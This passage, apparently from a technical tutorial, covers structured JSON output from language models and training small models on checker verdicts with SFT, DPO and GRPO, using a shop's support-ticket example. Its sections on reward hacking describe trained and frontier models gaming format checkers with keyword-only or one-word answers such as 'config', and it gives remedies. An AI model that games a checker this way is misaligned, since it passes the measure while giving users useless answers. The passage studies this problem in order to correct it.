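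The shop could do something similar with order numbers. Before each request, a program could list all the numbers in the email and build a schema that allows only those numbers and `null`. The model could still choose the wrong number, but it couldn't invent one or change a digit. Every email would need its own schema, so XGrammar, which compiles one in a few milliseconds, would be much more practical than Outlines, which takes several seconds. The program would have to recognise numbers written as "48 213" or "#48213", because the model couldn't return the right number if the schema left it out.

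### Valid JSON with wrong values

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured how often valid JSON contains the right values. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the output with a reference answer. These are the results on 5,000 short texts, with more weight on complex schemas:

| Model | Outputs that follow the schema | Values that are right | Outputs with every value right |
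|---|---|---|---|
| Schematron-8B | 99.0% | 75.4% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |

Schematron-8B, the smallest model in the study, follows the schema almost perfectly, but fewer than two in five of its outputs are completely right. The larger models also make many errors. Exact-match scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat, since it counts "United States" as wrong when the reference answer is "American". Other mistakes are real, such as changing a target age of "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35".

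Long inputs are much harder. On meeting transcripts averaging about 7,400 tokens, 96.5% of Schematron-8B's outputs followed the schema, but only 15.6% of the values were right. A shop that puts a complaint's whole history in the prompt should therefore test long emails separately.

Singh and colleagues also turned on schema enforcement for three large commercial models on these transcripts. The share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. Enforcement can make output easier for a program to parse, but it does little to correct errors that come from misunderstanding the text.

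### A procedure for choosing

For the support ticket, the shop can try the options in order and stop when the results are good enough:

1. Write a clear instruction with one example ticket, run it on a set of practice emails, and read the failures. Revise the instruction to address the faults that recur.
2. In both the checker and the ticket system, let code correct faults that have only one possible repair, such as a code fence around a complete object.
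3. Run the failed emails again several times. If many of them pass on a later attempt, add up to two retries and send whatever still fails to a member of staff.
4. If invalid JSON or wrong types remain common, turn on constrained decoding. Keep the format instructions in the prompt, allow `null` for missing order numbers, and continue to check the word limit with code.
5. If masking makes the priorities or order numbers worse, let the model write a short draft first, or add a field before `priority` in which it copies any deadline from the email. The software can delete that field before storing the ticket.
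6. If the values are still wrong, try a larger model, or train the small one on tickets of this kind.

The shop should compare the versions on its 200 test emails and count three outcomes separately. These numbers are invented:

| Outcome | Prompt alone | Prompt and masking |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 170 | 176 |
| Invalid | 20 | 0 |
| Valid but wrong | 10 | 24 |

Masking gives six more good tickets than the prompt alone, but it also raises the number of wrong tickets that enter the system unnoticed from 10 to 24. If staff handle every invalid ticket by hand, masking saves them 20 emails, but each unnoticed error may mean a mixed-up order or a missed deadline for a customer. For a shop that promises replacements by Friday, the prompt alone is probably better.

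## Training a small model on the checker's verdicts

Prompts, retries and masks do not change a model's parameters, so its tendency to make format errors remains the same from one request to the next. Further training can change that tendency. A checker makes this training easier because it can mark thousands of answers in seconds. A developer can use the checker's verdicts to choose example answers, to pair good answers with bad ones, or to reward the model directly.

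### Three uses of one verdict

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers. The developer collects answers to many prompts, runs the checker and keeps those that pass. Training then lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the goal. If x is a prompt and π(y₊ | x) is the probability the model gives to an answer y₊ that passed, the loss is:

L = −log π(y₊ | x)

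The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the good example answer. These answers can come from a stronger model. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues had several large open models answer prompts with added constraints. They kept an answer only if it passed every checker and a judge model found it coherent.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also learns from the answers that failed. Each training example is a prompt with one answer that passed, y₊, and one that failed, y₋. A frozen copy of the model from before this training, π_ref, serves as the reference:

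L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)] )

The first fraction measures how much more probable the good answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the bad answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to the fractions. Both fractions start at 1, which gives a loss of 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.49 if the good answer becomes ten times as probable and the bad one a tenth as probable.

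In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and the checker's verdict on each one becomes its reward. Pyatkin and colleagues add up the verdicts on all n constraints in a prompt:

R = v₁m₁w₁ + v₂m₂w₂ + … + vₙmₙwₙ

Here v is the verdict on a constraint, and the multiplier m and weight w can make some constraints count more than others. If every v is 1 or 0 and every m and w is 1, an answer that meets three of four constraints earns a reward of 3.

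Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward r with the others in the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. Suppose the shop's model writes eight tickets for one email and two pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for the two tickets that pass and −0.58 for the six that fail. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that email.

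### From one constraint to three

Wang and colleagues combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO, using only answers that the small model had written itself. The model had up to four attempts at each prompt. To help it, the researchers put one of its wrong answers into the prompt as a demonstration. The table shows the attempts at prompts with one constraint:

| Attempt | Prompts still unsolved | Answers that passed |
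|---|---|---|
| First | 9,865 | 6,945 (70%) |
| Second | 2,920 | 673 (23%) |
| Third | 2,247 | 104 (5%) |
| Fourth | 2,143 | 53 (2%) |

The model solved 79% of the prompts in total, compared with 55% when it made several attempts without a demonstration. The researchers attribute the difference to the demonstration. But the first attempt alone solved more prompts than all the attempts in the comparison run combined, so showing the model its mistake after a failure can't explain the whole gap. Either the first attempt also included a demonstration or the two runs differed in some other way.

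The researchers got a DPO pair from every failed attempt at a prompt that the model later solved. This produced 1,040 pairs, compared with 138 without demonstrations.

The model first learned from prompts with one constraint, through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The improved model wrote the training answers for prompts with two constraints, and after another round of training it did the same for three. The training was done in stages because an untrained small model meets three constraints so rarely that it would have produced few good examples.

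Supervised fine-tuning and DPO were both necessary. Before training, Llama 3 8B passed 16.7% of three-constraint prompts. After the first level, it passed 15.2% with supervised fine-tuning alone, 20.3% with DPO alone and 30.0% with one after the other. When the researchers continued with DPO alone through the higher levels, the score fell to 18.0%.

These are the results after all three levels:

| Model | VFF, three constraints | IFEval | InFoBench |
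|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.8 to 38.4 | 68.2 to 68.5 | 83.1 to 78.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.5 to 16.0 | 40.9 to 37.5 | 72.8 to 70.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.3 to 13.3 | 31.4 to 40.5 | 13.0 to 69.6 |

Llama 3 8B more than doubled its score on the kinds of constraint it was trained on. Its score barely changed on IFEval and fell five points on InFoBench, which tests general instruction following. Llama 2 7B's first InFoBench score is implausibly low, given that the 13B version scored 78.1. Something probably went wrong in that test, so the model's enormous apparent gain on InFoBench is unreliable.

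Human raters gave Llama 3 8B's answers to one-constraint prompts an average of 2.5 out of 5 before training and 3.7 afterwards. The rating covered both content and format, so the increase doesn't show that the content improved. The drop on InFoBench suggests that the content may have become slightly worse.

### Rewarding answers directly

Pyatkin and colleagues used the third method, reinforcement learning, in an approach called IF-RLVR. They wrote 29 new training constraints, called IFTrain, and combined them with those of IFEval. None of the 29 appears in IFBench. A program attached one or more constraints to each prompt and used a list of conflicts to avoid impossible combinations. The model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and a run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

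The starting point was a version of Tülu 3 8B that had already gone through general training with DPO:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (a judge model's preference in general chat) | 33.5 | 21.3 |

Some of what the model learned carried over to IFBench, whose constraints it had not been trained on. The model's score rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on word constraints and from 13.3 to 36.7 on sentence constraints. The fall on AlpacaEval is the first sign of a serious side effect, which later experiments examined more closely.

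Models trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints did best on both IFEval and IFBench, although IFEval has at most three constraints per prompt and IFBench at most two. Leaving IFEval's length or keyword constraints out of the training lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out letter case or visible formatting made almost no difference. Training on a wider range of numbers in the constraints than the test uses worked as well as training on the test's own range, and often better. If the shop trains a model to write short summaries, it should therefore vary the word limit in the training prompts instead of always asking for 20 words.

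The researchers also compared DPO with GRPO, using the same prompts and the same checkers:

| Starting model | Benchmark | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | IFBench | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B after general DPO | IFEval | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after general DPO | IFBench | 29.3 | 30.6 |

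GRPO scored 9 to 10 points higher than DPO on IFEval, but its lead on IFBench is small enough to be chance. The two methods also differed in training data. DPO used answers from five other models, whereas GRPO used the model's own latest answers. The best of those five models met every constraint in only 26% of the prompts. Of the answers that complied fully, 54% had a single constraint to meet and 2% had five, so the DPO data contained few hard examples.

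Hong and colleagues, who developed STAIF, compared the methods on their own training instructions. These are the strict prompt-level scores of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 24.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.8 | 29.2 |
| DPO | 78.1 | 35.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on all constraints | 81.6 | 41.3 |
| STAIF | 87.0 | 44.2 |

STAIF trains for different kinds of constraint in separate stages. The first stage uses a form of DPO to teach requirements that need judgement, such as an encouraging tone. Each good answer is paired with three bad ones, which a language model wrote from prompts in which the researchers had removed or reversed such requirements. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for the share of checkable constraints it meets. A language model wrote the checkers, which the researchers report are 96.3% accurate.

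The STAIF version of Qwen2.5-7B kept its general abilities. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, went from 7.4 to 7.5 out of 10. That is reassuring because IF-RLVR lowered AlpacaEval scores, but the MT-Bench result doesn't show whether answers to heavily constrained prompts remained useful.

### Constraints that the model almost never meets

GRPO can't teach a constraint that every answer in the group breaks. *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with adding up the verdicts. Meeting an easy constraint adds as much to the reward as meeting a hard one, so the model improves on the easy ones and makes little progress on the rest.

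They propose two remedies. Before reinforcement learning, they find the constraint types that the model meets less than half the time, collect up to 100 successful answers for each type, and fine-tune the model on these once. This took only 900 examples. During reinforcement learning, meeting a constraint earns a larger reward when fewer answers in the group meet it. For instance, if 14 of 16 answers are valid JSON and only 2 keep to the word limit, valid JSON earns 1 − 14/16 = 0.125 and keeping to the word limit earns 0.875. A second term rewards rare pairs of constraints in the same way.

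Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's strict IFBench score from 27.7 to 39.5, and the two remedies raised it to 48.4. The success rate on one group of training constraints stayed at 0% whatever the researchers did. One of these constraints was to copy the text between the 13th and 43rd characters, which is very hard for a model that works in tokens.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training open models, goes further and rewards an answer only if it meets every condition. This matches the needs of strict software, but it also makes it more likely that every answer in a group receives no reward. The method therefore suits a model that already meets all the conditions sometimes.

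### Answers written for the checker

A checker for commas or word counts doesn't test whether an answer is good. If its verdict is the only reward, a model can get the full reward for a useless answer. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving its purpose.

In an extreme example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt posed a maths problem about the best discount for a flower shop and required at least 972 words, at least six highlighted passages, the word "interview" at least five times, and four other keywords. The trained model wrote the required words in bold, over and over, and never attempted the problem. GPT-4.1, which was not shown the constraints, rated answers from before the training higher on both IFEval and IFBench prompts.

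Goldstein and colleagues found the same in another model, Qwen2.5-7B. When they trained it on IFTrain, its IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 43.0 within 180 steps, while the median length of its answers to a separate set of prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words. Some answers contained only the words that the constraints required, and later ones included empty headings and a single phrase repeated many times. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on the same collection of constraints and reported no measure of quality, so their score of 48.4 may partly reflect answers like these.

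In the most thorough study, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026), Yoon, Seo and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B, as well as Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with and without reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol, a large commercial model, rated how well the answers served the request on a scale from 1 to 10. When the checker's verdicts were the only reward, the average share of IFBench prompts passed rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the answers' average rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0.

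A strict constraint can make a good answer impossible, so some loss of quality would be unavoidable. To see how much, the researchers looked at individual prompts. Quality fell by 2.05 points where training had turned a failure into a pass, and by 1.26 points where the original model had already passed. The constraint can't explain the second drop, since the untrained model had met it with a better answer.

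One prompt was to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The untrained Qwen3 1.7B explained the function in three sentences and passed. After training, it replied with the single word "config", which also passed. Another prompt was to define four musical forms in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model put the symbols in front of the four names and defined none of them.

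Word constraints, which were hardest for the untrained models, brought the largest gains in compliance and the largest losses in quality. Three pairs of publicly released OLMo 3 models show a similar pattern. The version after reinforcement learning met more constraints but gave worse answers than the version before it. That training also covered other tasks, so the checkers may not be the only cause.

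### Frontier models can pass while saying little

Yoon and colleagues also tested leading commercial and open models on IFBench and used three strong models to judge the quality of the answers. Models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. All the tested models answered well when given the request without its constraints, but those with the highest constraint scores lost the most quality when the constraints were added back.

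In the clearest case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00. IFBench counts that reply as a complete success. Artificial Analysis, a widely used site that compares models, measures instruction following by IFBench's constraint score alone, so readers of its ranking can't tell a model that answers well within the constraints from one that barely answers.

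### Rewarding the answer as well as the format

One remedy is to include answer quality in the reward. Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score answers. If an answer met at least one constraint, they added 1 to its reward when it scored above 7, roughly the average score, and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. They made no adjustment for answers that met no constraint.

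| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before IF-RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checker's reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checker's reward and preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward nearly restored the chat score. The model kept less than half of its IFEval gain and about a quarter of its IFBench gain, though the researchers describe the loss in instruction following as slight. The combined run lasted 1,100 steps, so longer training might have recovered some of this loss.

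Other groups use a judge model to check answers against the specific request. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) uses a judge to work out what the user wanted and decide whether the answer provides it. An answer earns a reward only if it passes this test and meets every constraint, so "config" would earn nothing. *VerIF* (2025) uses code to check constraints such as length and a judge to check content and style. Although IFEval is scored only by code, adding the judge raised the model's score on it from 74.7 with code alone to 84.5 with both. The judge alone gave 76.2.

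Goldstein and colleagues wrote the content requirements into the task. In their training set, LIFT-Train, most of the reward depends on whether each section of a document covers what the prompt asks for. Qwen2.5-7B's answers didn't collapse into keywords, even when the training prompts had no outline and resembled IFTrain's, which suggests that the content requirements prevented the collapse. Their judge model was far from accurate when they compared it with people, but it was apparently accurate enough to keep empty answers from earning much reward. However, Qwen2.5-7B gained almost nothing on IFBench.

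### How CALIF uses likelihood

A judge or reward model has to run alongside training, which takes memory and time. Yoon and colleagues developed CALIF, a method that needs less of both because it uses the original small model as a rough test of relevance. The original model receives the request without its constraints and calculates how probable the new answer is. The likelihood ℓ is the average logarithm of the token probabilities, so it is at most zero, and a higher value means a more expected answer.

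When asked to explain relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence, the original Qwen3 1.7B gave an answer with an average log-likelihood of −1.25 per token, or a typical token probability of 29%. After training on the checker's reward alone, the model wrote only two sentences, one of them about the emojis. Their average log-likelihood was −5.05, or 0.6% per token. An answer that ignores the request is usually one the original model would have been unlikely to write.

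Simply rewarding high likelihood doesn't work, because a text that repeats itself is very easy to predict. CALIF therefore sets two limits for every prompt before training starts. The original model answers once with the constraints and once without them, and the likelihoods of these two answers, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, divide the scale into three regions:

| Likelihood of the new answer | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
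| Below ℓ₀ | Checker's reward | The answer may serve the request less well than the original model's did |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | Checker's reward plus 0.1, if the answer meets any constraint | The answer is about as expected as a normal reply |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 | The answer is suspiciously predictable and may be repetitive |

The checker's reward here is the share of constraints met. Suppose ℓ₀ is −1.6, ℓ₁ is −0.9, and three answers meet every constraint. An answer of bare keywords at −5.0 gets a final reward of 1.0, a normal answer at −1.2 gets 1.1, and a repetitive answer at −0.4 gets 0.

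Even a bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect, because GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group. If all eight answers to a prompt comply and four of them earn the bonus, A is 1 for those four and −1 for the others, so the bonus alone determines what the model learns from that prompt.

The researchers tested each part of the design on Qwen3 1.7B, with these results on IFBench:

| Reward | Prompts passed | Quality out of 10 | Average length in tokens |
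|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checker and a bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

The growing bonus produced long, repetitive answers, and removing the lower limit brought back the very short ones. A more familiar safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model, did worse than CALIF. When the penalty was strong enough to preserve quality, the model passed only 23.0% of the prompts.

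Across all five settings, CALIF raised the average pass rate from 27.0% to 34.6%, while quality barely changed, from 4.5 to 4.6. The increase in pass rate was a little over 40% of that from training on the checker's reward alone. On three broader benchmarks, where judge models mark answers against detailed criteria, CALIF improved on the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, and training on the checker's reward alone did so in 14.

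On one of those benchmarks, which scores format separately, the checker's reward alone still beat CALIF on format in four of the five settings. The researchers also tried a judge with 30 billion parameters in place of the likelihood test. With the judge, Tülu 3 8B gave slightly better answers than with CALIF (5.4 against 5.2) but had a lower pass rate (26.9% against 29.8%). CALIF's main advantage over a good judge is therefore that it needs less computation.

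### A judge's preferences instead of a checker

The developers of Apertus 1.5 found that a judge alone can teach format about as well as a checker. Xu and colleagues took their 8B model after supervised fine-tuning and trained it further in several ways:

| Further training | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| DPO on a fixed set of answers | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
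| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

In online DPO, the model writes several new answers to each prompt during training. A judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored these answers for helpfulness, and the best and worst formed a training pair. This training used no checker, although some prompts contained format constraints. The result on IFEval was practically the same as with verifiable rewards, and using both methods in turn worked best.

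DPO on a fixed set of answers from 24 other models didn't improve IFEval scores. GRPO may therefore have outperformed DPO in Pyatkin and colleagues' study mainly because the model learned from its own current answers.

The Apertus comparison does not test the limits of training on a checker's rewards, because only 80,000 of the 349,300 reinforcement learning prompts concerned instruction following. The others covered subjects such as mathematics and programming.

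Preference training also repaired a side effect of reinforcement learning in the 70B model. After reinforcement learning, the model's answers averaged 253 tokens and it scored 25.9 on AlpacaEval. Preference training raised the average length to 495 tokens and the score to 59.4, while keeping IFEval and Multi-IF within a point of their earlier scores. But using a judge does not guarantee good answers. When the developers applied online DPO to the 70B model straight after reinforcement learning, its answers became short and brittle, so they had to add a round of DPO on fixed answers before the online DPO.

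### Training for JSON and other structured output

Structured output suits this kind of training because a parser and a schema are enough to check nearly every answer. In June 2026, Liquid AI, a company that develops small models, published *IFStruct*, a benchmark for structured output. It asks for a few invented items, such as three poetry anthologies, in JSON or YAML (another plain-text data format). An answer passes only if its fields, types and item counts are correct, its values are permitted, and it follows any rule about code fences or extra text.

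The company used GRPO to train its own model of 350 million parameters, a twentieth of the size of a 7B model, on separate prompts from the same generator:

| Model | IFStruct |
|---|---|
| LFM2.5-350M, before training | 21.1% |
| LFM2.5-350M, after training | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.9% |

The tiny model overtook Qwen3.5-4B, which has more than ten times as many parameters. Liquid AI, which promotes small models for such work, designed the benchmark, the training data and the model, and the other models hadn't been trained on this type of prompt. On StructEval, a benchmark from another group, the same training raised the score only from 43.8 to 46.0, far below Qwen3.5-4B's 72.8. On the text part of Singh and colleagues' Structured Output Benchmark, the score rose from 56.1 to 68.0, but Qwen3.5-4B scored 81.0. The training therefore improved other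 structured output too, but by less than on Liquid AI's benchmark. Qwen3-8B scored far higher than the tiny model on all three benchmarks without such training.

IFStruct doesn't check content, so a model can fill every poem with a single word and still pass. Liquid AI advises developers who train on such prompts to add a measure of quality, such as a judge model, to the reward.

*RL-Struct* (2025) rewards a model separately for valid JSON and for the right structure. Without the reward for valid JSON, the model made many more syntax errors, and without the reward for structure, it left out keys. In *DACA-GRPO* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the share of outputs that followed a demanding schema from 60.6% to 69.4%, and a refined version of the algorithm raised it to 81.1%. That study used a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, which fills in a whole text over several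 passes instead of writing from left to right, so an ordinary model might respond differently.

Reinforcement learning isn't always the best choice. *SO-Bench* (2025) tested a 3B model that also reads images. Rewarding valid output helped the model follow schemas, but supervised fine-tuning on answers from much stronger models helped far more, and reinforcement learning afterwards added very little. The researchers suspect that a model this small can't learn much from its own attempts.

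### Training on support tickets

For the shop, supervised fine-tuning is the natural first step. It could have a stronger model write tickets for a few thousand old emails, if its privacy rules allow that, and keep those that pass the checker. The 200 test emails must stay out of the training data. If the tuned model still fails too often, the shop can move on to reinforcement learning, with a reward that covers the content as well:

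| Part of the ticket | Condition for the reward |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | The checker finds no broken constraint |
| Priority | It matches the priority a person recorded |
| Order number | It matches the number a person recorded |
| Summary | A judge model finds that it reports the problem and the customer's request |

Without the last row, the summary "Lamp" would get a perfect score because it has fewer than 20 words. A model that tries many answers will eventually learn to write very short ones, since they never break the limit.

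Errors in the checker also matter more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. The first version of the shop's checker accepted `true` as an order number. In supervised fine-tuning, one such ticket among thousands of examples would do little harm. But if the checker's verdict were the only reward, the model would get the full reward every time it wrote `true`, and could learn to write it whenever an order number is hard to find.

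During training, the shop should track the average length of the summaries and have someone read about twenty accepted tickets every hundred steps or so. In Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, the reward was already perfect at step 180, and the problem was visible only in the answers.
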